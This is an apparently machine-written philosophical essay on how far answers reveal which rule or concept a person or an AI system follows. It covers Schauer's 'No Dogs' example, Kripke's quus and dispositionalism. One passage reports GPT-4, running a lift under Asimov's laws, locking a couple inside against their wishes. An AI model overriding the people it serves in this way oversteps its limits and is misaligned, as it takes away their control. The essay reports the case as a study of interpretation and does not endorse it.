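# How far behaviour shows which concept or rule a person or a machine-learning system is using

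## What is it to apply the same rule by a different criterion?

When people or computer programs apply general rules and words to particular cases, an observer often wants to know the basis for their answers, for example which rule a clerk is following or which feature of a photograph leads a program to label it "dog". The observer usually has little evidence beyond the answers and any explanations given with them. Philosophers have long argued about how much we can infer from such evidence. Psychologists face the same problem when they study how people use words, as do computer scientists when they test the systems they have built. Part of the difficulty is that two people can accept a rule in the same words and still disagree about a case.

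For example, a restaurant owner might put up a notice, "No Dogs Permitted", to stop pets disturbing customers. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) describes four visits to this restaurant, taken from an earlier experiment on people in *Moral appraisals guide intuitive legal determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023). The visits cover every combination of whether a visit breaks the rule's wording and whether it defeats the rule's purpose.

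| Visit | Against the wording? | Against the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Joe brings his unruly pet dog | Yes | Yes |
| Derek, who is blind, brings his well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| Bill brings his naughty pet monkey | No | Yes |
| Steve has dinner with colleagues | No | No |

Suppose two regular customers, Ana and Ben, both accept the notice and would recite it in the same words. They agree that Joe broke the rule and Steve did not. But Ana thinks Derek broke it and Bill did not, while Ben thinks the reverse. Ana's answers match whether a dog was present, and Ben's match whether customers were disturbed.

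Legal theorists discussed a similar restaurant example long before the experiments. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) treats rules as generalisations that fit the reasons behind them imperfectly. A ban on dogs is over-inclusive when it excludes a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive when it fails to exclude other troublesome animals (his examples are bears and pigs). Some people follow the wording even in those cases, treating the generalisation as what Schauer calls entrenched. Others follow the reason behind the rule and use the rule itself as a rule of thumb. He regards these as two ends of a continuum, and someone in between weighs the value of having a firm rule along with everything else.

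In the strict sense of the word, Ben is not following a rule at all. As Greenawalt (1997) summarises this view in *The Nature of Rules and the Meaning of Meaning*, a true rule creates some pressure to conform even where its justification does not apply, so the ban still covers dogs that would not disturb anyone. Whether Ana and Ben apply one rule in two ways, or only Ana applies it, therefore depends partly on what counts as a rule. In either case, they use different criteria to reach their answers.

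### Terms for describing the disagreement

The stated rule is the wording that a person or a model accepts or produces, here "No Dogs Permitted". A verdict is an answer about one case, such as "Derek broke the rule". The criterion is the feature or combination of features that determines the verdicts. For Ana it is being a dog, and for Ben it is disturbing customers. A third customer, Chen, might condemn only Joe, because for him a visit breaks the rule when the animal is a dog and disturbs people. Chen need not be confused. Schauer observes that letting in a guide dog seems to assert less authority than stretching the same rule to keep out bears and pigs, and someone persuaded by this would excuse Derek without condemning Bill.

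People can also state a rule differently while the criterion stays the same. In Greenawalt's account of Schauer, a rule against men wearing hats in church can exist even if people state it in different ways.

The extension of a word or rule is the set of all cases to which it applies. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, defines it for general terms as the class of all entities of which the term is true. The extension of "dog" therefore contains Joe's animal, Derek's animal and every other dog. Ana and Ben can agree completely about that class, but their verdicts give "breaks the rule" different extensions, so looking up "dog" in a dictionary will not settle their disagreement.

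A disposition is what someone or something would answer if given a case, whether or not the case ever comes up. If for ten years the only visitors are people with unruly dogs and people with no animals, Ana and Ben will agree every time. Their dispositions still differ, because Ben would excuse a guide dog if one arrived and Ana would not.

### Why the same extension need not mean the same concept

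A concept here is what a thinker must have to think of things as, for example, having hearts, though philosophers disagree about what that is. If a concept were just its extension, the set of things it applies to, an observer could identify it by finding out what a person applies it to. The usual counterexample comes from Quine, who wrote that the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning. Bealer (1998), in *Intensional entities*, extends the point to concepts, holding that the concept of a well-formed creature with a heart and the concept of a well-formed creature with a kidney are distinct even though they cover the same animals. One sign of this is that, necessarily, creatures with kidneys have kidneys, but it is false that, necessarily, creatures with hearts have kidneys, since there could have been an animal with a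 heart and some other way of cleaning its blood.

If the restaurant were in a town where every dog is noisy and no other pet is, Ana's and Ben's criteria would pick out exactly the same visits. No actual customer would reveal the difference between them, but a question about an imaginary guide dog would. Imagined cases can thus separate criteria that actual cases do not, though they may not separate all concepts. Bealer reports that most philosophers think some concepts are distinct even though they are logically equivalent. For example, any flat triangle with three equal sides, real or imagined, has three equal angles, yet a pupil can think about the sides without thinking about the angles.

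Quine himself would not have relied much on the difference in meaning. He complained that, even if we grant that there are meanings, it is unclear when we have two of them and when we have one. Someone who shares that doubt can still accept that Ana and Ben use different criteria, because the difference would show in their answers. The doubt is about whether there is a further fact about which concept each of them has.

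### Five explanations of a divergent verdict

Ana thinks that Derek broke the rule and Ben thinks that he did not. That pair of verdicts, taken alone, does not show a difference of criterion. A tester has to separate at least five explanations, any of which could produce it:

- A different criterion. Ana goes by whether the animal is a dog, and Ben by whether it disturbs customers.
- Different beliefs about the facts. Both go by disturbance, but Ana believes that Derek's dog growled at a waiter and Ben does not.
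- A different threshold for a vague word. Both go by disturbance and both know that the dog whimpered twice during the meal. Ana counts that as disturbing customers, and Ben does not.
- A slip or random variation. Ben goes by the wording, as Ana does, but ticks the wrong box. A minute later he would answer as she did.
- A different reading of the question. Both think that Derek brought in a dog against the notice. Ana answers that question, while Ben hears "Did he break the rule?" as asking whether Derek deserves blame.

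Beliefs about the facts are the easiest to control, because a tester can supply the facts. Describing Derek's dog as well trained, for example, gives people little reason to expect a growl. The criterion can also change while the facts stay the same. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019, *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*). This reduced the number of planets from nine to eight, although Pluto itself had not changed.

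Telling a different criterion from a different threshold takes more care. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, explain the difference with the word "sport". If everybody goes by physical effort, some people will count both hiking and darts as sports, some will count only hiking and some neither, but nobody should count darts and leave out hiking. People who go by rules and competition will tend to put darts ahead of hiking, so a reversal of the order is evidence of a second criterion. Ana condemns Derek and lets Bill off, while Ben does the opposite. No single scale of offence produces both patterns, wherever each of them sets the threshold. Chen condemns only Joe, whom Ana condemns too, so these four visits cannot show whether he uses a different criterion from hers or the same one with a higher threshold.

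People's answers are also less regular than the sports example suggests, and a single reversal might be a slip. A tester can ask again, but a changed answer can have more than one explanation. Verheyen and colleagues gave sixty students the same category questions twice, about a month apart. The students changed about 16% of their answers for the ordinary categories (fish, sports and tools). The researchers then used a statistical model to group the students by the pattern of their answers. It put 73% of them in a different group in the second session for at least one of the study's six categories. They conclude that some students had changed their criterion, not just their threshold. Each placement rests on only 20 or 24 answers, so some of the moves could be noise, but a tester still cannot assume that every changed answer is careless.

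When the question is whether someone violated a rule, people may read it in different ways. *Rule is a dual character concept* (2023) starts from the finding that when someone blamelessly goes against a rule's text, about half of participants say that he violated the rule and the rest say that he did not. Two of the studies gave results incompatible with the explanation that people take "violated" to imply blame. Later ones supported the idea that the concept of a rule has two sets of criteria, one descriptive and one normative, each of which fixes a sense in which the concept applies. If so, Ana and Ben might both have both senses of the concept but have answered using different ones. It would then be hard to say whether they differ in criterion or in how they read the question.

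### Classifiers and language models

The same explanations apply to machines, with some adjustments. A classifier is a program that takes in a case, often an image or a passage of text, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "breaks the rule" or "does not break the rule". Its makers usually supply training examples, which are cases with the desired label attached, instead of writing out the criterion. A training procedure then adjusts numbers inside the program until its labels match the desired ones as closely as possible. If every example resembled Joe's visit or Steve's, a classifier could match all the labels by responding either to dogs or to disturbance.

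A language model is a machine-learning system that learns to predict text and can answer questions. Given a question, it computes a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If it picks at random according to these probabilities, the same question can get the answer "yes" on one occasion and "no" on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The lower the temperature, the more often the software picks the most probable continuation.

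Testers therefore draw many answers to the same question. In one experiment, Nunes and colleagues put the cases to 240 separate instances of each model. The resulting percentages need careful reading. People who divide evenly over Derek may form two groups that each answer consistently, but a model that answers "yes" in half of its samples is one system. Its even split could reflect a borderline case, an unclear question or alternation between two criteria.

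### Courts, examiners and people who write rules for models

In a court, the difference between Ana and Ben is partly about who decides. Schauer treats rules largely as devices for allocating power. A police officer enforcing a limit of fifty-five miles per hour has to find out how fast a car is going, but an officer told to "ensure safe driving" also has to decide what is safe. The distinction also matters to litigants, who contest a finding of fact with evidence and a criterion with legal argument. In a high-stakes example cited by Verheyen and colleagues, a French court in Tarbes departed in 2015 from an earlier ruling by the country's supreme court of appeal that nobody can commit involuntary homicide on a fetus. They read the decision as changing what it means to be a person.

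Examiners want to know whether a student has learned the method or something else that yields the same marks. Nunes and colleagues imagine a teacher who sets the homework questions as an exam. Memorisation would explain a good result just as well as learning would, so fresh questions on the same material would be a much better test of learning.

People who write rules for language models often depend on a model to apply them. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises answers using written principles, and a model also judges which of two answers fits a principle better. Those judgements guide further training. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that "minimize harm" might cover only physical harm or also emotional and reputational harm, and that a model might switch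 between the two readings unpredictably. They also told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, a deadly virus was spreading outside, and a couple insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their safety. Courts limit unexpected interpretations through precedent, appeals and shared canons of interpretation, but the researchers find no comparable safeguards in the training of models.

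Divergence of this kind seems to be common. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a study in which those applying the same written principles agreed with one another only 73% of the time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares models' verdicts on the same scenarios when a rule is presented alone and when it appears within a full set. The verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount for between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules, depending on the model. The models were more lenient with the full set, even on some of the highest-ranking rules in OpenAI's published specification for its models, including one about trying to prevent imminent real-world harm.

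Neither result shows that the criterion changed. A model given dozens of other rules may in effect be judging whether the conduct is excusable on balance, which is a different question. Two systems that disagree may have interpreted the facts of a scenario differently. The rule-writer needs to know why the verdicts differ before redrafting. Adding a number can make a vague threshold precise, and adding a sentence can supply a missing fact, but neither will help much if the verdicts depend on a feature the rule doesn't mention.

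## Can past answers fix which rule someone is following?

Years of verdicts at the restaurant could fit Ana's criterion and Ben's equally well, but a single verdict about a guide dog would fit only one of them. The problem is harder in arithmetic, because it is unclear whether any record of answers could be long enough to show which rule someone is following.

The best-known example comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to write number series for orders such as "+1" and "+2", and tests him on numbers up to 1000. She then asks him to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she objects, he replies that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples does not help, because he got those right. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may naturally understand the order as other people would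 understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and 6 up to 3000. He compares the pupil to someone who reacts to a pointing finger by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

The teacher will want to say that she meant 1002 all along. Wittgenstein allows her to say so, but asks what it was for her to mean it. She probably did not think about the step from 1000 to 1002, and she certainly did not think about every later step, such as 100034 to 100036. She might say that she meant the pupil to write the next number but one after each number. Wittgenstein replies that they still have to settle what follows from that sentence at any given stage.

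In section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein states the general difficulty. A rule apparently cannot determine any course of action, because with some ingenuity we can interpret any action as following it. We could equally interpret any action as breaking it, so actions would neither accord nor conflict with the rule. He then says that this paradox rests on a misunderstanding. Philosophers still disagree about whether his main point is the paradox or this diagnosis of it.

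### Kripke's "quus"

The American philosopher Saul Kripke built an argument from these remarks in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", so many philosophers credit it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein" or "Kripkenstein", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*.

Suppose that Ruth has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (The choice of 57 doesn't matter, since everyone has some limit of this kind.) Somebody asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic then asks why she is so sure that the answer is not 5. Perhaps in the past she used "+" for another function, called quus, which Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, defines in the same way as Kripke. With ⊕ as the sign for quus:

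- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

All of Ruth's past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. If she meant quus and wants to go on using "+" as before, she should say 5.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild, but he thinks that if it is false, some fact about Ruth must make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) and Wright's *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* (1984) set out the argument roughly as follows.

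1. If Ruth meant plus and not quus, something in her past behaviour or her past mental life made that so.
2. Grant her perfect recall of both, so that she would be aware of any such fact.
3. The fact must single out plus from all the functions that resemble quus. It must also show why 125 is the answer she should give, and not merely the answer that she feels like giving.
4. No candidate meets these conditions.
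5. So there was no fact about which function she meant.
6. Tomorrow the sceptic can argue in the same way about what she means today, and he can do so for any person and any word. So there are no facts about what anyone means by anything.

Step 2 separates this argument from more familiar kinds of scepticism. A sceptic about memory holds that something did happen yesterday, but that our powers are too weak for us to know what. Kripke's sceptic gives Ruth ideal powers and argues that there is still nothing for her to find. His conclusion is about what facts exist, and he uses the question of what Ruth could justify to reach it. Most commentators read the argument this way, though the encyclopedia notes some dissent.

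The argument depends almost entirely on step 4. Ruth's past answers can't fix which rule she is following, because there are only finitely many of them. Asking her for more sums won't help much. Once she has answered 125, the sceptic has to drop this version of quus, but he can define another that starts to differ from plus at a higher number. A tester can rule out any particular rival rule by asking the right question, but can't rule out all of them.

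Ruth might cite an instruction she once gave herself, such as "put the two heaps together and count". The sceptic will ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps, in her old sense of the word, to count a heap was to count it in the ordinary way unless one of the two heaps combined to make it held 57 things or more, in which case the result was 5. She could explain "count" with a further rule, but he can ask what the words in that rule meant. She also can't exclude quus by recalling that she once thought, "I don't mean any function that changes its behaviour at some number", because that thought excludes quus only if "changes" meant what we assume it meant. Wright makes the general point that only a general thought could cover all the cases, and that such a thought helps only if we presuppose its interpretation.

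A mental image does not fix the rule either. Ruth may picture two heaps of pebbles whenever she adds, but she still has to apply the picture to 68 and 57, and she could apply it in a quus-like way. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about "red". If someone says he picks out red things by choosing the colour whose image comes to mind, he still has to know which colour that is. Wright argues that even if Ruth had a special feeling whenever she meant addition, recalling the feeling would not be enough. She would also have to recall that it went with addition, and whether she can recall that is the question at issue.

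Kripke also rejects the idea that the missing fact is Ruth's disposition to answer with the sum, the proposal that philosophers have discussed most.

The second demand in step 3 is open to dispute. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, separates a question about words from a question about thoughts. Ruth uses the word "table" intentionally, so its meaning ought to guide her and make sense of what she says. The question about thoughts is what makes her thought about tables and not about "tabairs", Kripke's invented word for chairs at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and tables anywhere else. Reiland thinks the demand for guidance does not apply to this second question, because having a thought about something cannot always be an intentional action. If he is right, some theories that fail as accounts of what Ruth's words mean could still be true of her thoughts.

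### How "quus" differs from "grue" and "gavagai"

Kripke called the problem the most radical and original one that scepticism had yet produced, but he also drew analogies with Quine, Nelson Goodman and David Hume. This combination is the first complaint in *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language*. The three puzzles do look alike, because in each the evidence fits an unwelcome hypothesis as well as the natural one.

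The philosopher Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue at a given moment if it is green and the moment is before some future time t, or if it is blue and the moment is t or later. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit both "emeralds are always green" and "emeralds are always grue", although the second implies that emeralds will be blue from t onward, which nobody would predict. Goodman's problem is to explain what makes it rational to project "green" into the future and not "grue". He takes for granted that we know what both words mean, and that emeralds will in fact have some colour after t.

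Kripke's sceptic can use the same predicate for a different purpose, to ask Ruth how she knows that she did not mean grue by "green". The question is about her past use of the word, so she would face it even if she knew the colour of every emerald, past and future.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist translating a language that no outsider has studied. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might instead apply to undetached rabbit parts, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, and anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but he would first have to translate "the same", and he can adjust that translation to suit whichever reading of "gavagai" he prefers. Quine concluded that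 two incompatible translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no fact would make one of them the right one.

| | "Grue" | "Gavagai" | "Quus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which generalisation does the evidence support? | Which translation is right? | What made it true that Ruth meant plus? |
| Evidence allowed | The emeralds examined so far | What speakers say, and would say, in observable circumstances | All of Ruth's past behaviour and her whole mental life |
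| Do the rivals differ over some new case? | Yes, over the colour of emeralds after t | Not over when to say "gavagai" | Yes, over 68 + 57 |
| What is in doubt | Which predictions are rational | Whether there is one right translation | Whether anyone means anything |

Quine assumes that only public behaviour counts, so a critic can resist him by appealing to what the speaker has in mind. Ruth has already tried that appeal against Kripke's sceptic. Plus and quus give different answers to a sum that anyone can ask, whereas no new case would make someone who means rabbit and someone who means undetached rabbit part disagree about whether to say "gavagai".

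The comparison with Goodman also gives Wright a reply to Kripke. Ruth's past sums do not prove that she meant plus, but they could still give us a reason to prefer plus to quus, unless Goodman's problem has no solution either. Kripke had already argued that a criterion such as simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about the facts, but that if there is no fact about what Ruth meant, there are no real hypotheses to choose between. Wright objects that this assumes what the sceptic's argument is supposed to establish, that there is no such fact.

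Wright gives this reply little weight because he thinks it misdescribes Ruth. In his view, she doesn't work out what she means by "+" by looking for the best explanation of her past sums. That seems correct, but an examiner marking her work does have to reason in roughly that way, so the reply is more useful to the examiner than to Wright. Forty correct sums are evidence that Ruth is adding, in whatever sense the examined emeralds are evidence about the unexamined ones.

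### Can agreement in a community replace the missing fact?

Kripke rejected the conclusion that all language is meaningless, calling it "incredible and self-defeating". The "sceptical solution" that he attributes to Wittgenstein is modelled on Hume's account of causation. On Hume's view, people who say that one event caused another express an attitude towards a regularity they have observed and don't report any further fact. Wittgenstein, as Kripke reads him, similarly concedes that the sentence "Ruth means addition by '+'" states no fact, and asks instead when people may assert it and what use they have for it.

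Roughly, other people may say that Ruth means addition by "+" if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums. She can make recognisable mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, but answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be too bizarre. This practice is useful because it identifies people whose sums others can rely on, which matters to a customer buying five apples from a grocer. It also follows that nobody has any basis for ascribing a meaning to a symbol that only one person could ever use. Others will not say that Wittgenstein's pupil means "add 2" as they do, and there is no deeper fact about what he means that they might have missed.

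One objection is that a whole community can be wrong. Suppose that everyone in an isolated town learned to add without carrying, so they all answer 28 to 19 + 19. Because their answers agree, Kripke's conditions allow them to say of one another that they mean addition. Yet they seem to be making a mistake, which would be impossible if agreement made their answers correct.

Kripke's conditions cover when people may ascribe a meaning. They don't define the right answer to a sum, so he does not have to say that agreement makes an answer correct. The townspeople might also discover the mistake themselves, for example if somebody puts 19 stones together with 19 more and counts 38, and the rest agree that they should redo the sum. This works only because they agree about counting. If they shared an error that none of their checks would ever expose, a visitor could call it an error by her standards,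 and they could call her answers wrong by theirs. Nothing else in Kripke's solution would make either side right.

John McDowell thinks this gives up too much. We ordinarily suppose that a word's meaning settles which uses of it are correct, whether or not anybody later approves of them. He argues that if meaning did not settle this, nobody could mean anything by a word. Wright had argued for a related conclusion in an earlier book, that a community is ultimately no better than a single speaker at supplying such independent standards.

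Wittgenstein's remarks on agreement are more guarded than the objection suggests. He denies that agreement decides what is true, and says that people agree in the language they use, not in their opinions. He also says that what we call measuring depends partly on a certain constancy in the results. On this view, people must generally agree before anyone can be said to add, but they can still all get a particular sum wrong. He gives no test for telling a widespread mistake from a different rule, and the town without carrying could be a case of either.

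The sceptical solution has a further problem, which Wright considers more serious. Whether "19 + 19 = 38" is true depends on what it means and on the numbers. If there is no fact about what it means, it is hard to see how there could be a fact about whether it is true. The same applies to every other sentence, including the sceptic's own conclusion. Kripke's account also assumes that people associate certain conditions with the sentence "Ruth means addition". But they have used that sentence only a finite number of times, so the sceptic can ask what fact determines that they associated those conditions with it rather than some quus-like variant. Wright therefore thinks that anyone who accepts the sceptical argument has no way to limit its consequences.

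George Wilson proposes a milder reading, on which the argument refutes one picture of meaning, in which speakers first single out a property and then attach a word to it. He suggests instead that what we mean is settled only over time. Past answers would then help fix the rule, and so would later ones. Alexander Miller objects that the sceptic's challenge applies to this proposal too.

### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

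Several philosophers reject the paradox rather than try to accommodate it. They usually begin with the second paragraph of section 201, where Wittgenstein observes that the argument gives one interpretation after another, each of which satisfies us only until we think of the next. He infers that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that we see it in what people call obeying the rule or going against it. A person can follow a signpost without first choosing an interpretation of it, because she has had a certain training and there is a custom of using signposts.

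McDowell argues that Kripke overlooked the possibility of understanding a rule without interpreting it. The sceptic assumes that whatever is in Ruth's mind is like a mark on paper, which could stand for plus or quus until somebody interprets it. McDowell sees no reason to accept that assumption. If Ruth's understanding of "+" doesn't need interpreting, she doesn't need a second rule for applying the first, so there is no regress of rules.

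The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difficulty as a conflict between three claims: that meaning plus by "+" guides Ruth's answers, that a state of meaning can bear more than one interpretation, and that nothing that can bear more than one interpretation can guide anybody. McDowell denies the second claim. The encyclopedia argues that he must still explain how meaning guides Ruth, and that it remains fair to ask what makes 125 correct and 5 incorrect. Miller tries to supply this explanation for McDowell. He holds that training lets Ruth apply the rule without a further inference, but that nobody can describe the training without already using notions of meaning. A critic may feel that this leaves the question unanswered. McDowell would reply that the critic wants an explanation of meaning from the outside, and that no such explanation exists. Whether Wittgenstein thought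 this is a separate question. Zalabardo (2003), in *Wittgenstein on Accord*, argues that neither Kripke nor McDowell interprets Wittgenstein's remarks satisfactorily.

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argue similarly in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984), but put more emphasis on the relation between a rule and its applications. They consider this relation internal, meaning that writing 1002 after 1000 is part of what adding 2 is. Nobody could understand the rule and leave open whether 1002 accords with it, so no interpretation is needed to connect them. They also treat understanding as an ability, and Wright cites them when he compares the two. Ruth can have the ability to add and still get a sum wrong.

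On this account, the teacher had reasonable evidence that her pupil could follow "+2", and then found that he couldn't. She was mistaken about him, and no paradox follows. Baker and Hacker's view does not determine how many correct answers she should have waited for, and Wittgenstein doubts that such questions always have an answer. He discusses a pupil who is learning to read aloud, and asks which word was the first that the pupil really read. He says the question makes no sense unless we lay down a definition, such as the first word in the first run of fifty that the pupil reads correctly.

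### First-person authority and irreducible meaning

Wright's main reply is directed at the sceptic's demand that Ruth derive what she meant from facts of some other kind, rather than simply say that she remembers. Wright applies the same demand to perception. Suppose I claim to have seen rain yesterday, and a sceptic forbids me to assume any knowledge of what I perceived. I may cite damp ground, newspaper reports and how things now seem to me to have been, but all of that is compatible with my having seen no rain. By the sceptic's reasoning, there is therefore no fact about what I saw. Since this is absurd, Wright concludes that the demand is fair only where the knowledge in question has to rest on inference.

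Wright thinks that we may know what we mean without inference, because we ordinarily know our intentions without it. If I intend to prosecute anyone who trespasses on my land, I don't discover this by studying my recent thoughts. I can recognise certain thoughts as expressing the intention because I already know what I intend. The intention also covers any number of trespassers I have never considered. Kripke had asked how a finite state of a finite mind could have a content that covers so many cases. Wright finds this no more puzzling than the fact that "all trespassers will face prosecution" has a consequence for each trespasser. So Ruth may have had a general intention about "+", which she can recall to answer the sceptic.

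Wright grants that the ordinary notion of intention might turn out to be incoherent, and claims only that the sceptic's argument has no force against it. He later proposed that a person's own best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends, which would help to explain why we normally take her word for it. Ruth may know what she means without inference, but the examiner still has to infer it from her answers and from what she tells him.

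Paul Boghossian asks why the missing fact has to consist in something else. Perhaps meaning addition is a state of its own kind, which we can't explain in terms of behaviour, feelings or anything more basic. Kripke had considered this and called it desperate, since it leaves the state mysterious and does not show how a finite state could rule out quus. Boghossian replies that this is not an argument, because Kripke did not show that irreducible facts of this kind are objectionable. However, Boghossian prefers to apply the idea to the contents of thoughts, and does not find it plausible for the meanings of words.

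He and Wright have since found a problem with the idea that rules guide us, and it remains even if meanings are irreducible. If following a rule involves inferring what it requires in the present case, and inferring is itself a way of following a rule, then each inference requires another before it. Wright concludes that in the most basic cases nothing really guides us. Miller denies that any such inference takes place, for the reasons he gives in defending McDowell.

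Boghossian has also argued that if there are definite facts about meaning, they cannot supervene on the other facts. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. If he is right, two people could give all the same answers and be alike in every other respect that we can describe without mentioning meaning, yet mean different things by "+". Ruth's past sums would then be evidence about which rule she follows, but they would not fix it, even together with every physical fact about her. Other philosophers who regard meaning as irreducible claim only that we can't explain it in more basic terms. This leaves open that people who mean different things by "+" must also differ in some other way.

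## Do dispositions to answer new cases fix the rule?

Ruth would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 before the sceptic did. Her dispositions cover many sums she has never met, so they might settle what her past answers leave open. Dispositionalism builds on this idea. Its simplest form holds that Ruth means addition by "+" if she would answer every question of the form "x + y = ?" with the sum, and quus if she would give the answers for quus instead.

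Dispositionalism is attractive partly because it is reductive. It explains what someone means through facts we can state without mentioning meaning, much as we can explain a glass's fragility by saying what would happen if somebody struck it. It would also let testers find out which rule someone follows by asking more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an attack on dispositionalism also threatens two of the most popular kinds of theory about the content of thoughts, one based on a thought's role in reasoning and the other on its causes.

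### Kripke's three objections

Kripke's first objection is that dispositions are finite. Ruth could add two 100-digit numbers if she had enough paper, but most numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sums. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it agrees with plus for every pair of numbers Ruth could handle and gives 5 for all the others, and her dispositions will fit both functions.

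A person's dispositions also include dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose Smith, like the people in the isolated town, adds without carrying and answers 28 to 19 + 19. We would normally say he means addition and has made a mistake. But if his dispositions determine what he means, then he means some other function, for which 28 is the right answer, and he could hardly ever be wrong about his own rule.

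The remaining objection is that being disposed to give an answer does not justify it. If someone asks Ruth why she answered 125, she can't defend her answer by saying that she was always going to give it. Kripke writes, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." He accepts that someone who means addition may fail to give the sum, through a slip or lack of capacity, but she should still answer 125.

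Philosophers such as Anandi Hattiangadi and Åsa Wikforss deny that meaning creates obligations in this way. The word "blue" applies correctly to an American postbox, but whether Ruth ought to call it blue depends on whether she wants to tell the truth. If they are right, a theory of meaning only has to divide her possible answers into correct and incorrect ones. Many recent dispositionalists also set aside the meanings of words and try to explain the contents of thoughts, to which, as Reiland argues, the demand for guidance does not apply. Neither response helps with the problems of finitude and error, which both concern which answers count as correct.

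### Ideal conditions and self-correction

Simon Blackburn replies to the objection about finitude by comparing Ruth to a glass. A glass has dispositions to break at infinitely many places and times. We can say that it would break if somebody struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody could get it there before it decayed. In a similarly extended sense, Ruth may be disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers. She would accept the answer she would reach by repeating her existing procedures often enough.

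Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing in any relevant way, but Ruth could not handle enormous numbers without becoming a very different creature. She might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show she has the potential to become world champion.

The ideal conditions are also hard to specify. If we describe them neutrally, as a larger brain, a longer life and unlimited paper, we have no idea how Ruth would answer. Kripke thought that such changes might drive a person mad, or even make her answer in a quus-like way. If we describe them as whatever changes would let her go on adding, our description already relies on the rule that her dispositions were supposed to fix. Corresponding changes would let someone who meant quus go on giving quus answers.

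Extended dispositions might also account for error. Smith might withdraw his answer after counting stones, and we could treat his disposition to correct himself as showing what he means. This fits many ordinary slips. But people sometimes give up a right answer because they check it badly or because a confident friend disagrees. We could exclude those cases by considering only corrections that bring Smith closer to the sum, but that would assume that he means addition.

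### Building long sums out of short steps

Jared Warren (2020) tries to avoid imagining an enlarged brain by crediting Ruth with complex dispositions made up of simple ones. *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism* (Podlaskowski 2012) discusses related views, which base meaning on dispositions to complete simple tasks.

Column addition shows how this could work. In each column, Ruth looks at two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, writes a digit, notes the new carry and moves left. There are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, and she can handle all of them. What she does in a column does not depend on how many columns she has already finished. If she meant a function that differs from addition at some enormous number, she would have to treat some column differently, and she has no disposition to do that.

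This seems to me a real advance on the appeal to an enlarged brain, but it doesn't remove the problem of error. Suppose Ruth has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a slip in each column. Her chance of getting a 10,000-column sum right is then 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or less than one in 20,000, so her actual dispositions, joined together, would almost never produce the correct answer. Warren therefore has to exclude these slips, and he accepts that his answer to the finitude problem depends on answering the error problem.

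He answers that only some dispositions count. Ruth means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal when nothing interferes with her general cognitive functioning, which rules out drunkenness, exhaustion and mind-altering chemicals. On Reiland's account of the view, her disposition is stable if she gives the same response after checking and rechecking. None of these conditions is defined in terms of addition or meaning.

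Miller and Olivia Sultanescu argue that this isn't enough. Suppose Ruth is sober, rested and stably disposed to answer with the sum. She might mean addition and be answering correctly, or she might mean some quus-like function and be making mistakes wherever it differs from addition. Warren must describe normal situations in a way that excludes the second possibility for infinitely many such functions. Miller and Sultanescu don't see how to do that without saying that Ruth means addition.

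Warren could reply that the second possibility is not a real one. If his theory is true, someone with Ruth's stable dispositions thereby means addition, and an opponent who says otherwise is assuming that the theory is false. But Warren then needs to give a reason to accept the theory. Andrea Guardo asks why the dispositions that remain after we exclude apparent mistakes should determine what someone means, when the person's full set of dispositions includes the mistakes. The question matters for Smith, who may be sober and rested, check his work twice and get 28 each time. Warren's conditions then count 28 as the answer that fits what Smith means. That may be right if no check would ever change his mind, but it seems wrong if he simply learned the method badly at school.

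### Explaining the answers, and a sense that they fit

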